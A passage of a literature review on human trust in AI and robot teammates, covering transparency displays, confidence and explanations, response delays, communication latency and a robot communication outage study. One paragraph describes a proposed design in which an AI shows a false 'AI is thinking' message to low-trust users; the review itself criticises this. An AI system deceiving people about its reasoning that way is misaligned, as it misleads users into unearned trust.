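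Level 1 shows the operator where the vehicle is going. Level 2 lets her catch a mistaken assumption. For example, she may know that the squad won't need the water until evening, so the vehicle should be saving its battery. Level 3 lets her judge whether a late arrival is acceptable and plan for a longer delay.

Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may manage with just the proposed action and its projected result, without the reasoning. Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the early experiments in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* and pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

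Chen and colleagues also warn that more transparency should not always increase trust. If the display shows that the vehicle often misjudges soft ground, the operator should trust it less there.

### Testing the levels with a simulated planner

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a simulated AI planner offered two plans and recommended one. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, each with a different display. The first display showed only the plans. The second added the planner's reasoning, such as how it weighed speed and coverage, and the third also added projected results and uncertainty. In three of the eight missions in each block, the recommendation was wrong because the planner did not account for outside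 information such as the commander's intent.

Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the basic one. The figures for the basic display and the last column are calculated from those numbers.

| Display | Accepted right recommendations | Rejected wrong recommendations | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
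| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who always took the recommendation would have been right in 62.5% of missions, and people with the basic display did only slightly better. The fullest display helped people both accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. If it had only made them more sceptical, they would also have rejected more right recommendations. Uncertainty information helped mostly with rejecting wrong plans, which suggests that it prompted people to question the recommendation when they had reason to.

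Chen and colleagues' 2018 review describes this result as better calibrated trust, but the result concerns appropriate reliance. The trust ratings are harder to interpret. People trusted the planner's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, although the planner was wrong equally often with both. They may have trusted it more because the fullest display showed its limits, or they may just have liked that display better.

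Two features of the experiment favoured transparency. Participants received the mission information that the planner had failed to use, so they could check its reasoning against that information. The supporting information on the display was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. In a real vehicle with a faulty sensor, the display could show the planner's reasoning accurately and still mislead the operator.

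A replication by Stowers and colleagues, also described in the 2018 review, separated uncertainty from the other projections. People again performed best with the fullest display, but they took longer to respond. Bhaskara notes that an early account of the replication gave too few statistics to show whether the differences in how often people accepted correct recommendations were reliable.

Uncertainty information was less useful in a monitoring task, where participants did not have to accept or reject a plan. Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) had people watch a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a supply robot through its display. The researchers tested situation awareness by asking about the robot's reasoning and what it would do next. People answered better when the display included projected results than when it showed reasoning without projections. Adding uncertainty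 information did not improve their answers further. Trust ratings were also highest with projections, and were slightly but not significantly lower when the display added uncertainty.

### Showing how confident the system is

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a changing confidence display could help people see when to doubt a system, which an overall accuracy figure cannot show them. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator with an AI system that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other 15 also had a continually updated display of its confidence.

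The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. When their first response to the ice did not work, they were more likely to reverse it. Both results are evidence that they used the system's advice better. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. This is the closest result in this section to a test of calibration, although it covers only overall accuracy.

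Updated confidence can help people decide when to follow an AI system. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time in ordinary conditions, which cover three quarters of cases, and 35% of the time in the rest, or 80% overall. A person who is right 60% of the time in all conditions, and who knows only the 80% figure, does best by always following the system. If a display shows which conditions apply, the person can follow the system in ordinary conditions and use their own judgement otherwise. Their accuracy then rises to 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 60%, or about 86%.

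The gain depends on the display showing the system's limits accurately. If it also shows high confidence under the difficult conditions, the person has no reason to stop following the system and stays at 80%. The National Academies committee identifies this as an unsolved problem for AI systems that cannot recognise when they are near the limits of their abilities.

The way a system presents uncertainty also matters. Chen and colleagues (2014) point out that a change in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, although it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest showing ranges or graphics instead of single probabilities, but acknowledge that findings conflict on the best format. They describe a 2013 air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues in which showing the uncertainty in aircraft speed and heading worked better than showing the system's single probability estimate.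 In another experiment, by Rovira and colleagues, performance fell less under heavy demands when coloured markings showed how reliable each piece of information was.

Later results on confidence and uncertainty displays have been mixed. The National Academies committee cites a 2019 experiment by Kunze and colleagues in which uncertainty information helped people take over from an automated system and raised their trust in it, but also increased their workload. Other studies found no increase in trust. An accurate warning can be useful because it lowers trust, so that finding alone doesn't count against the displays.

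### When explanations raise acceptance of everything

Explanations of individual answers have had less encouraging results than the planner experiment, which gave people extra information about a mission they already knew something about. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports user studies on three sets of decision problems, including the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The AI system was about as accurate as the participants, and the two together did better than either did alone. Explanations did not increase this benefit, and they made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

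Accepting more advice in this indiscriminate way doesn't change average accuracy when the person and the AI system are equally accurate. Suppose each answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 42, and each is right on 21 of those. If the person chooses between the two answers at random, they still get 70 right on average, however often they pick the system's.

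The result changes if the system is better than the person. Suppose the person is right 60% of the time and the system 80%. They now disagree on 44 questions, of which the system has 32 right and the person 12. If the person switches at random in half of the disagreements, the person finishes with 70 right answers on average. If explanations persuade the person to switch in 70% of the disagreements, the average rises to 74. Accuracy improves even though the person is no better at telling right advice from wrong, and 74 is still below the 80 the system would score alone.

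A better team score after adding explanations is therefore weak evidence of better calibration. For the same reason, the gains reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* may not reflect better calibration.

Explanations can persuade people for reasons unrelated to their content. The National Academies committee, drawing on Lee and See, describes three ways an explanation can lead to trust. A person may respond to how it makes them feel, to how familiar its language sounds, or to its reasoning. Only the reasoning gives them grounds for telling a good answer from a bad one. An AI system that sounds like a pilot may gain some of the trust people give to pilots, whatever it says. The committee also cites studies from 2019 in which explanations with no meaningful new information led people to rely on a system too much.

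### Gains over people and gains over the AI system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI systems together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people were stronger than the AI system, and to fall short when the system was stronger.

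Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to search, read and extract data. They gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI system alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier review, so the pattern doesn't come from the older AI systems alone.

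*AutoAnalysis* also found larger gains over people alone when the AI system gave an explanation. The apparent conflict with the experiments by Bansal and colleagues may not be real, because explanations can raise a person's score by making them follow a stronger system more often, as the worked example showed. The gains over people alone were also larger when the system was stronger than the person. Studies that provided explanations may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the association as a lead for future experiments. They add that their checks of the automated pipeline were small.

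A more promising result for human-AI teams, though also exploratory, comes from tasks in which people and AI systems handled different parts. The combination then did better relative to both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. In most explanation experiments, a person reviews the system's answer to every question, while a team with a remote vehicle usually divides the work. Those experiments may therefore be weak evidence about whether a display helps people supervise a vehicle.

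Both reviews measure performance, and neither can show how well people calibrated their trust. Results also vary so widely between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any one task.

### When is it worth checking?

The verification account may explain why transparency helps in some tasks but not others. People can accept advice blindly or spend time and effort checking it. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort, given the loss people would expect from accepting blindly. If checking remains as hard as before, people have little reason to do it, and the explanation may only reassure them.

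Suppose a vehicle's route advice is wrong 20% of the time, and following a wrong route wastes 30 minutes. An operator who accepts the advice without checking loses an average of 6 minutes. If she needs 10 minutes to check the route against camera footage, it makes sense not to check. If the explanation includes a picture of the fallen tree and its position on the map, she can check the advice in one minute, which makes checking worthwhile. If the explanation says only that the planner gave safety a high weight, she would still need 10 minutes to check.

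A confidence display shows the operator where errors are likely, which helps her judge how much time she risks losing if she doesn't check. If it shows a 65% chance that this route is wrong, she would lose an average of 19.5 minutes by accepting it unchecked, so even the 10-minute check is worth making. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes and she can reasonably skip the check. She will then sometimes accept a wrong route, which counts as overreliance in an experiment, although her decision made sense given the time a check takes.

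The account fits the experiments reasonably well. Mercado's participants could quickly compare the planner's reasoning with what they knew about the mission. Checking an explanation of an answer to a law school question may take nearly as much thought as answering the question. But these interpretations come after the fact, because none of the experiments described here varied only the effort needed to check an explanation.

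The account also assumes that people can judge how good their check is. A fluent explanation may feel like a check even if it only restates the system's answer. Someone who lacks the relevant knowledge or an independent source of information cannot verify the advice, however much effort they put in, and must rely on the system's track record.

### Workload and information that gets in the way

Chen and colleagues expected transparency to increase workload because every addition to a display takes some attention. Experiments have not consistently found this. Mercado's participants reported no more workload with the fullest display than with the basic one, and took no longer to decide. Self-reported workload did not rise significantly in the supply robot experiment either. However, in a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, cited in the 2018 review, information about sensor accuracy and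 uncertainty helped people classify targets but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

In Stowers's replication, response times rose but reported workload did not, so a questionnaire may miss some of the burden that transparency adds. Bhaskara describes a 2015 route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people spent longer at each checkpoint when the display explained the AI system's suggestions. People who also saw predictions about fuel use took no longer than those who saw only the reasons, but they used more fuel. Bhaskara also notes that researchers had yet to test whether time pressure or extra work would remove the benefits of transparency. A delay of a few seconds could matter when an aircraft is icing up, though it may not when someone is planning a patrol.

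The clearest example of unhelpful detail comes from another series of experiments by Wright and colleagues. Participants guided a simulated convoy through a city while watching for threats and answering messages, and an AI system sometimes recommended a new route. One version of the system gave only the recommendation, a second added a reason such as dense fog, and a third also showed how old the fog report was.

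People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with the reason alone than with either of the other versions. Adding the report's age cancelled the benefit, probably because people did not know how to interpret it. An hour-old fog report might mean that the fog had cleared or spread. Chen and colleagues also report in their 2018 review that people trusted the system least in the version where they performed best. Lower trust therefore went with better reliance in this task, a possibility raised in the 2014 model.

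In a second experiment, participants could see information about both routes. The reasons no longer helped participants overall, and people prone to complacency performed worse than others when the display included reasons. The usefulness of an explanation therefore depended on what people could already see and how prone they were to complacency.

These results suggest that it is worth showing a reason on the display when the operator can compare it with something, and uncertainty when she can act on it by choosing another plan or looking more closely. Information that meets neither condition still takes time to read and may increase trust without justification.

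Researchers also disagree about when to provide the information. The National Academies committee reports one argument that AI systems which keep learning need more live transparency, because an operator's understanding of them soon goes out of date. Others argue that crews in demanding situations have no attention to spare, so they should learn how the system works beforehand, in training and briefings, and review its reasoning afterwards. The committee recommended research on which information to provide before, during and after an operation, since the answer is likely to depend on how hurried the operation is.

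## How does delay change trust and coordination?

In the transparency experiments, people saw the AI system's information as soon as it was ready. Over a slow link they have to wait, and they draw conclusions from the wait. What they conclude and how they respond depend on the kind of delay. Someone who asks for advice may wait a few seconds for the answer. Someone steering a remote vehicle sees it respond late to every command. Messages between teammates on different planets take minutes each way.

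### Seconds before an answer

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first two, people imagined that they were admissions or sales officers and received predictions from either a colleague or an algorithm. Some predictions came "immediately" and others "after a long pause". People rated the algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate than its fast ones and were less willing to use them, but the effect was reversed for the colleague's predictions.

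The third study, with 486 people, examined why. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of the colleague's predictions at 3.34 when they were fast and 4.85 when they were slow, while the algorithm's rating fell from 4.91 to 4.69. People thought slower predictions took more effort in both cases. About four in five considered prediction difficult for a person, and a similar proportion considered it easy for an algorithm. Perceived effort explained the colleague's gain but was unrelated to how accurate people thought the algorithm was, so something else must explain the algorithm's loss. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, but did not test this.

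Delay hurt the algorithm only slightly in that study, but the effect grew with repetition in the fifth study, where 236 people rated 12 football predictions that were either all fast or all slow. Fast predictions scored 0.44 points higher than slow ones on the first trial and 0.78 points higher on the last. The matches were still a week away, so the algorithm's accuracy cannot explain why the gap widened.

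The seventh study tested reliance by having 200 people choose three of 12 predictions, with a small bonus for each one that came true. The response times shown were about 1 to 3 seconds for fast predictions and 11 to 13 seconds for slow ones. People chose fast predictions 63.5% of the time. Americans, who knew the league less well than the British participants, favoured speed more strongly. The researchers had assigned the response times at random, so speed was unrelated to accuracy and preferring fast predictions made no difference to people's bonuses on average.

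Participants in these studies only read about delays, whereas Maehigashi and Yamada (2023) made people wait in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*. An AI system, a robot or a person announced that it would need between 1 and 20 seconds to identify the emotion on a face, and participants then chose whether to rely on this partner or answer themselves. In an online experiment with 100 people, trust and reliance fell as the announced wait grew. The partners were fictitious and participants never saw their answers, so they had little besides the wait to judge by. A second experiment, with a physical robot and usable data from 17 students, showed the same effects, but weaker.

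Maehigashi and Yamada attribute part of the fall in reliance to lower trust, but some of it may have been impatience. Choosing a slow partner meant sitting through the delay, and a person who avoided a 20-second wait may simply have wanted to finish.

### Experiments in which waiting helped

*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports experiments with a different result, which Park and colleagues first published in 2019. People made simple visual judgements with advice from an algorithm. When the algorithm was slower, they followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less, so their reliance was more appropriate. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own estimate with how the algorithm might have reached its answer.

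*The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) also found an advantage for slow answers. In a laboratory experiment with 116 students, long response times were associated with less algorithm aversion, or reluctance to use an algorithm's advice. This held for tasks that called for quick intuition and for those that called for deliberation. The result doesn't show whether the students were right to rely on the advice.

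People who use chatbots may have come to expect a pause. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people wrote or sought advice with the help of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. Each answer began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the answers as less useful than the 9-second group did. Trust ratings, the number of prompts people sent and how often they copied the model's text did not differ significantly. The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure whether people relied on the model appropriately.

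In the most recent experiment, reported in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people saw the view from a drone through a virtual reality headset and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. One AI assistant marked each object immediately, while another took longer but was more accurate. When the assistant was wrong, people still decided correctly 50.2% of the time with the fast assistant and 61.1% with the slow one.

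People were better at telling right advice from wrong when the assistant was slow. Their answers matched the slow assistant's in 90.3% of cases when it was right and 38.9% when it was wrong, compared with 87.1% and 49.8% for the fast assistant. Baker and colleagues describe the reaction to the fast assistant as "blind compliance", which is too strong, because people who complied blindly would have matched its wrong answers every time, and these people did so only about half the time.

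Baker and colleagues argue that people followed the slower assistant's errors less because the delay let them form their own view first. But that assistant was also more accurate, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of timing. Greater accuracy alone is an unlikely explanation, since people normally comply more with a more accurate assistant, but its errors may have been easier to spot. The paper's results for teams of up to eight come from combining individual records afterwards, and the team members never communicated.

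### Why the results conflict

| Experiments | How people met the wait | What a longer wait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues | Read about it | Lower perceived accuracy and less reliance |
| Maehigashi and Yamada | Heard its length before choosing who would answer | Lower trust and less reliance |
| Park | Waited during a visual task | More reliance on good algorithms, somewhat less on bad ones |
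| Lebedeva and colleagues | Received advice after a short or long response time | Less algorithm aversion |
| Tan and colleagues | Waited for a chatbot | Higher ratings for thoughtfulness, no clear change in trust or behaviour |
| Baker and colleagues | Watched the scene before a more accurate assistant marked it | Less agreement with wrong advice |

The length of the wait cannot by itself explain the conflicting results, because waits of around ten seconds lowered ratings in the football study and raised them in the chatbot experiment. Perceived effort is not a sufficient explanation either. Among the 140 chatbot users who noticed a delay, 31% thought the system was deliberating, which fits the higher ratings for thoughtfulness. But trust did not rise with those ratings, and effort did not make the algorithm seem more accurate to participants in Efendić and colleagues' study.

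In two further studies with 100 people each, Efendić and colleagues told participants that some predictions were difficult because only one or two pieces of information were available. When the prediction was difficult, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones. When it was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one study, and speed made no difference in the other. People may therefore accept a pause before an answer when the question is hard and distrust it when the question is easy. However, these results combine predictions from human colleagues and algorithms, and for algorithms alone speed had no significant effect. Tan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of waiting depended on whether people were creating something or asking for advice.

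Whether people could do something useful while they waited may matter more than any of these other differences. Park's participants had a visual task to think about, and the drone operators could look at the object. People who read about a slow prediction gained no thinking time from it, and those who chose a slow partner to judge a face did not see the face themselves. In the chatbot experiment, only five people described using the delay productively, for example to plan their next question, and behaviour barely changed. This explanation fits the results reasonably well, but none of the experiments directly varied whether people could use the wait.

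If *Adjust for Trust* (2025) is right, the position of the pause matters too. It proposes two ten-second pauses, matched to how much the person trusts the AI system. People with low trust would see a message that the AI is thinking before they see its advice, although it does no extra thinking. People with high trust would see the advice first and then have to wait before deciding. The pause after the advice gives people time to examine it, but the message about thinking invites them to trust the system for a false reason.

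### When the link causes the wait

In most of these experiments, people had reason to believe that the AI system itself was slow. On a poor link, though, nearly all of the wait may be the signal's travel time. If an underwater robot 10 km away worked out its answer in half a second, the crew would still wait about 14 seconds after asking. They might mistake the delay for hesitation, even though distance caused almost all of it.

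The confusion is plausible because people rarely know what causes a delay. Of the chatbot users who noticed a delay, 14% suspected a technical problem such as a bad connection, most often after the longest waits. Variable latency could also erode confidence. Tan and colleagues cite research in which people lost confidence when answers came faster or slower than they had come to expect. An AI system that always takes half a second to compute will look erratic on a link whose latency keeps changing.

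An answer could show its computing and transit times separately, such as "computed in 0.5 s, in transit for 7 s", and one result suggests that this might help. Efendić and colleagues asked people how likely they were to disregard an algorithm's prediction and consult a colleague. Those who knew nothing about its speed gave almost the same rating (3.54) as those who knew it was fast (3.48), while those who knew it was slow gave 3.90. The higher rating therefore seems to come from learning that the algorithm was slow. Showing that the algorithm was fast and the link slow might prevent this, but the experiment did not test that.

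### Lag in remote control

A one-second delay is harmless in a conversation with a chatbot but makes a machine hard to steer. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work on computer interfaces that put the maximum delay for direct control, such as dragging an object across a screen, at about 0.2 seconds. They also cite an experiment in which an extra half second after each action led people to explore less of a dataset.

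Suppose an operator steers a rover that moves at 1 metre per second, and signals take 1.5 seconds each way. Her picture is 1.5 seconds old, and her command takes another 1.5 seconds to arrive, so the rover turns 3 metres past where she saw it. She may also think it hasn't responded and turn the wheel further. The rover then turns too far, she corrects in the other direction, and its path becomes a zigzag. She might conclude that the rover steers badly, although it has followed every command exactly.

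Operators can avoid this with a strategy known as *move-and-wait*. They command a short movement, wait until they have seen the result, and only then command the next. Each decision then rests on a picture of a rover that has stopped, so the picture is still accurate when the command arrives. The cost is time:

total time = number of moves × (time per move + two-way latency + thinking time)

The rover in the example would cover a 60-metre route in 60 seconds without stopping. In 20 moves of 3 metres, it needs 140 seconds, because each move takes 3 seconds of driving, 3 seconds of signal delay and 1 second of thinking. With a 20-minute round-trip delay, which is possible between Earth and Mars, the same 20 moves would take about 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the rover would stand still for nearly all of it.

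The operator can save time with longer moves. Five moves of 12 metres take only 80 seconds on the shorter link, but the rover covers 12 metres before she can react to a rock. Her choice of move length depends on how far ahead she can see and how well the rover can handle hazards on its own. If it can detect rocks and stop, she can send it a destination and let it steer.

Latency can increase reliance without increasing trust. An operator who would check the AI's progress every 3 metres on a fast link may let it cover a full 60 metres unchecked on a slow one, because checking would take most of a day.

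### Giving a swarm time to settle

Waiting between commands can also improve the result when the machine is a swarm, a group of robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours. After each command, the swarm needs time to settle into a stable formation or a common direction, and a new command that arrives too early can scatter it. Researchers call this benefit of waiting *neglect benevolence*.

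Suppose a group of drones starts 40 metres out of formation, and the error halves every 10 seconds. The group can turn together once the error is down to 5 metres, which takes 30 seconds. If it has to turn earlier, it splits. An operator who intervenes after 10 seconds by ordering a turn, because the drones look disorganised, will cause the split she was trying to prevent.

If signals take 5 seconds each way, the operator sees a picture that is 5 seconds old, and her command takes another 5 seconds to reach the drones. She can safely send the turn command when her screen shows an error of 10 metres, because the error will have halved by the time the command arrives. If she waits for the screen to show 5 metres, she loses 10 seconds. The larger danger is that she sees no reaction to her first command and sends a second, which arrives while the drones are still responding to the first.

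The repeated command might look like distrust in the log, but the operator had only assumed from the delay that her first command was lost. An acknowledgement from the drones, with an estimate of when they will have settled, would help her decide whether to wait. The estimate would have to allow for the signal's travel time in both directions.

### Conversations with a delay

Research on delays between people shows what happens when both sides can adapt. In *Understanding the Impact of Communication Delays on Distributed Team Interaction*, Krausman (2019) studied 30 pairs of people who acted as intelligence analysts, with no AI system involved. Each person received half of the clues to a fictitious terror plot, and the two had to combine them by talking over an audio or video link. Krausman delayed the sound and picture by 0, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds, and each pair worked through six sessions.

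Trust in the partner, trust in the equipment and the accuracy of the solutions did not change significantly with the delay. But frustration ratings were about 40% higher with a 1.6-second delay than with no delay. Pairs took 1.2 minutes longer to finish with a 0.8-second delay than with none, and they shared fewer clues at 1.6 seconds than at 0.8 seconds. Sharing fewer clues might have led to worse decisions in a task with less repetition in the clues, or in one that kept changing.

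Several features of the experiment may have protected trust. All the participants came from the same laboratory, and neither person in a pair could solve the plot alone. They also rated themselves as fairly experienced with communication technology, so they may have experienced delays before. Krausman contrasts their patience with a 1971 study by Brady in which people blamed their partner for disruption that the delay had caused. Pairs who already knew each other reported more trust in their partner's competence and reliability at every level of delay, which suggests that knowing a partner affects trust more than a one-second delay does.

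The pairs also changed how they talked. In some pairs, one person read out all their clues before the other replied, while other pairs combined several clues into one statement. A few chatbot users told Tan and colleagues that they put more into each prompt when the answers were slow, though the logs showed no significant drop in the number of prompts. Fewer, fuller messages seem to be a natural response to delay, whether the partner is a person or a chatbot.

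### Minutes between messages

Two people can hold a conversation with a delay of 1.6 seconds but not with a latency of ten minutes each way, so Krausman's results provide little evidence about how trust would fare at the longer delay. The effects on coordination are easier to work out, because many of them follow from the timing alone.

Every question and answer takes 20 minutes, so a conversation with four rounds takes 80 minutes, not counting the time to think. Putting all four questions in one message cuts this to 20 minutes if none depends on the answer to another. If one does, the sender can cover both cases, such as "if the battery is above 40%, drive to site B, otherwise stay where you are".

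Messages can also cross. Suppose a rover asks at 10:00 whether to drill at site A. At 10:05 it finds soft ground there and asks whether to drive to site B instead. The controller receives the first question at 10:10 and replies "yes, go ahead". When the reply arrives at 10:20, the rover could take it as an answer to the second question and set off for site B, which the controller has not yet approved. Even if the controller sends a correction as soon as the second question arrives at 10:15, it will not reach the rover until 10:25.

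A simple protocol for writing and answering messages can prevent this. Each message has a number and a time, and each reply names the message it answers and repeats the decision: "reply to message 1, sent 10:10: drill at site A". The rover can then work out that the controller sent the approval before its warning about the soft ground arrived. It should treat the approval as out of date and wait for the next reply. The protocol adds a few words, but without them the rover would need another 20 minutes to find out what "yes" meant.

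It also helps if the sender states the earliest time a reply could arrive. A person who sends a question at 14:00 and knows that nothing can come back before 14:20 has no reason to read the first 20 minutes of silence as a refusal or a breakdown. Someone who doesn't know this may resend the question, and the rover could act on it twice unless both copies have the same number.

### From human partners to AI teammates

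Delay affects the timing of messages in the same way for any pair of teammates, so numbering messages, bundling questions and repeating decisions should help as much with a rover as with a human crew. An AI system may follow such rules more consistently. But it also has to reason about what its teammate knew when writing a message, and a system built for instant replies may treat the latest message as the latest instruction.

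People's tolerance for delay is less likely to carry over to human-AI teams. Krausman's partners knew they were both struggling with the same link and could agree on a way around it. A person may not be as understanding of an AI system, and Efendić and colleagues' participants gave a slow colleague credit for effort but not a slow algorithm. The human pairs also spent only about three hours together, while in the football study the penalty for slow predictions grew over just 12 trials. The pairs' steady trust is therefore weak evidence about whether an operator will still trust a rover after months of late answers.

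## What happens to trust when messages are lost or the link fails?

A person who knows the delay can work out when to expect a late answer, but when no answer comes, they have to guess why. The link may be down, or the AI system may have broken down or be busy with something else, and the person often can't tell which. Few experiments have deliberately interrupted contact with an AI teammate. In one, two robots stopped responding for three minutes, and in another, operators saw their screens update less often. Studies of other failures, such as faulty displays and misheard speech, help show how much of the lost trust comes from the link.

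### Three minutes without a response

In December 2023, 22 people in Bristol took turns searching a large room for imaginary gas leaks with two small wheeled robots. Most participants were members of the public, and none had more than limited experience with robots. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) describes this Wizard of Oz study, in which two hidden experimenters drove the robots. No participant voiced any suspicion of this in the interviews afterwards.

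Each person carried a tablet and scanned ten codes that stood for pipework. Five marked safe valves, which the person could check alone for one point each. The other five marked damaged pipes, which were worth five points each but needed a robot. The person pressed a button to call one, and it drove over and pointed its camera at a second code for ten seconds. Between calls, the robots circled the room scanning codes of their own.

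The link worked throughout for half the participants, but for the rest, the robots did not respond to any calls from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet first showed "Possible communications problem" and then responded to every call with "Robot is unavailable", while the robots carried on around the room. At six minutes, the tablet showed "Communications restored", and the robots responded again.

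| Average per person | Link worked | Three-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robots afterwards | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Messages to the blue robot | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Messages to the red robot | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| Scans done alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Joint checks with either robot | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Time to finish | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same experiment, is the source of the trust percentages. Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire before and after the search. The difference between the two groups afterwards was statistically significant. Average trust in the outage group fell from 73.3% to 60.5%, but with only 11 people, a fall of that size could be chance (p = 0.22). Part of the gap between the groups arose because trust rose among people whose link worked.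 The evidence that the outage lowered people's existing trust is therefore weaker than the evidence that it left them with less trust than they would have had with a working link.

People in the outage group sent nearly three times as many messages. Milivojevic and colleagues suggest that frequent messages may mean a robot seems unpredictable. The extra messages may also just be retries, because a person whose call fails has to call again. A system that infers trust from message logs, as Li and Zhang's does, could therefore misclassify an operator with a bad link as distrustful.

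The outage added 2 minutes and 13 seconds to the search, less than the outage lasted, probably because participants could continue with the checks they could do alone. They completed about as many joint checks as the other group, so many must have gone back to the robots once contact returned. Reliance, measured this way, held up even though trust was lower. But participants had little choice, since only a robot could help them earn the five points.

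The researchers use the term *satisficing trust* for trust good enough for the team to keep working. By that standard, the outage did limited damage. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), a later framework from the same project, extends the idea to measuring and managing trust during a mission.

### How people explained the silence

In interviews, some participants suspected a technical fault, such as a signal problem or a robot that could not handle two requests at once. Others assumed the robot was doing something more important. A third group thought the robot was rude or selfish, and one of them argued that a request from the person in charge should come first.

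Participants' explanations could also change as failures added up. One participant first suspected a communications error, but after three or four failed calls "started to wonder whether there was an integrity issue", meaning that the robot might not be committed to the team's goals. This account fits the questionnaire results, in which people in the outage group lowered their ratings of the robots' integrity and of how much the robots acted as part of the team, compared with the group whose link worked.

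The set-up made the harsher explanations fairly reasonable. "Robot is unavailable" appeared as soon as a person called, so something had evidently received the call. Participants could also see both robots driving, sometimes right beside them, and a moving robot that does not answer a call looks more like one that is refusing than one that has lost contact. An operator whose rover has gone behind a hill cannot see it and may worry more about a breakdown than about selfishness. Nobody has tested whether people explain silence differently when the robot is out of sight.

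*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which 38 people played a firefighting game and a simulated robot declined a call for help over a working link. When the robot replied only "I'm busy", average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 on a ten-point scale. When it explained that it first had to help someone leave the building, trust fell almost as far, from 7.95 to 4.74. The explanation made a difference only later, when trust was recovering. These falls cannot be compared directly with the Bristol results, because the researchers used a different scale and measured trust straight after the refusal. But they suggest that a team could lose a lot of trust if a person mistakes an outage for a refusal.

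Participants in Bristol most often reacted to the silence by calling the other robot, which is a good way to test whether the link or the first robot has failed. Suppose a shared link is down 5% of the time, and each robot independently breaks down 5% of the time. If one robot doesn't answer, a link failure and a robot failure are about equally likely. If the second robot doesn't answer either, the probability of a link failure rises to about 95%, because two separate breakdowns at once are unlikely.

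Calling the same robot again provides much less evidence. Four calls during one outage all fail for the same reason, so they amount to one piece of evidence. In the simple counting model, a person who has counted eight successes and two failures has a trust of 0.80. Their trust falls to 8/14, or 0.57, if they count each of the four unanswered calls as a separate failure, but only to 8/11, or 0.73, if they count the outage as a single failure. The participant who began to doubt the robot's integrity after several calls may have made the mistake of counting each call separately, although the robot's visible activity gave other grounds for doubt.

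### Was the lower trust a mistake?

Lower trust in a robot that does not respond may be justified. The robots in Bristol could not be reached for three minutes of a search that lasted about eight and a half, so they were available about 65% of the time. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, quote an item from an adapted version of the same questionnaire that asks what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. Someone who answered that question accurately after the outage would have given a lower figure than someone whose robots always came. The 60.5% average covers many other items, so its closeness to 65% proves nothing, but the drop in trust need not be an overreaction.

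The experiment therefore measured a change in trust, not miscalibration. To measure calibration, the researchers could have asked people during the search how likely a robot was to answer the next call. The right answer would have changed twice within a few minutes. It was zero in the fifth minute and close to 100% in the seventh. A person who said "60%" both times would have been badly calibrated, even though 60% is a fair description of the whole session.

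Some participants said that their trust recovered only partly once the robots responded again. One described having "half trust", because the robots had shown that they could cut out for a long period. This is also defensible, because a first outage is evidence that there may be a second, and a person who had no reason to expect one before should now plan for it.

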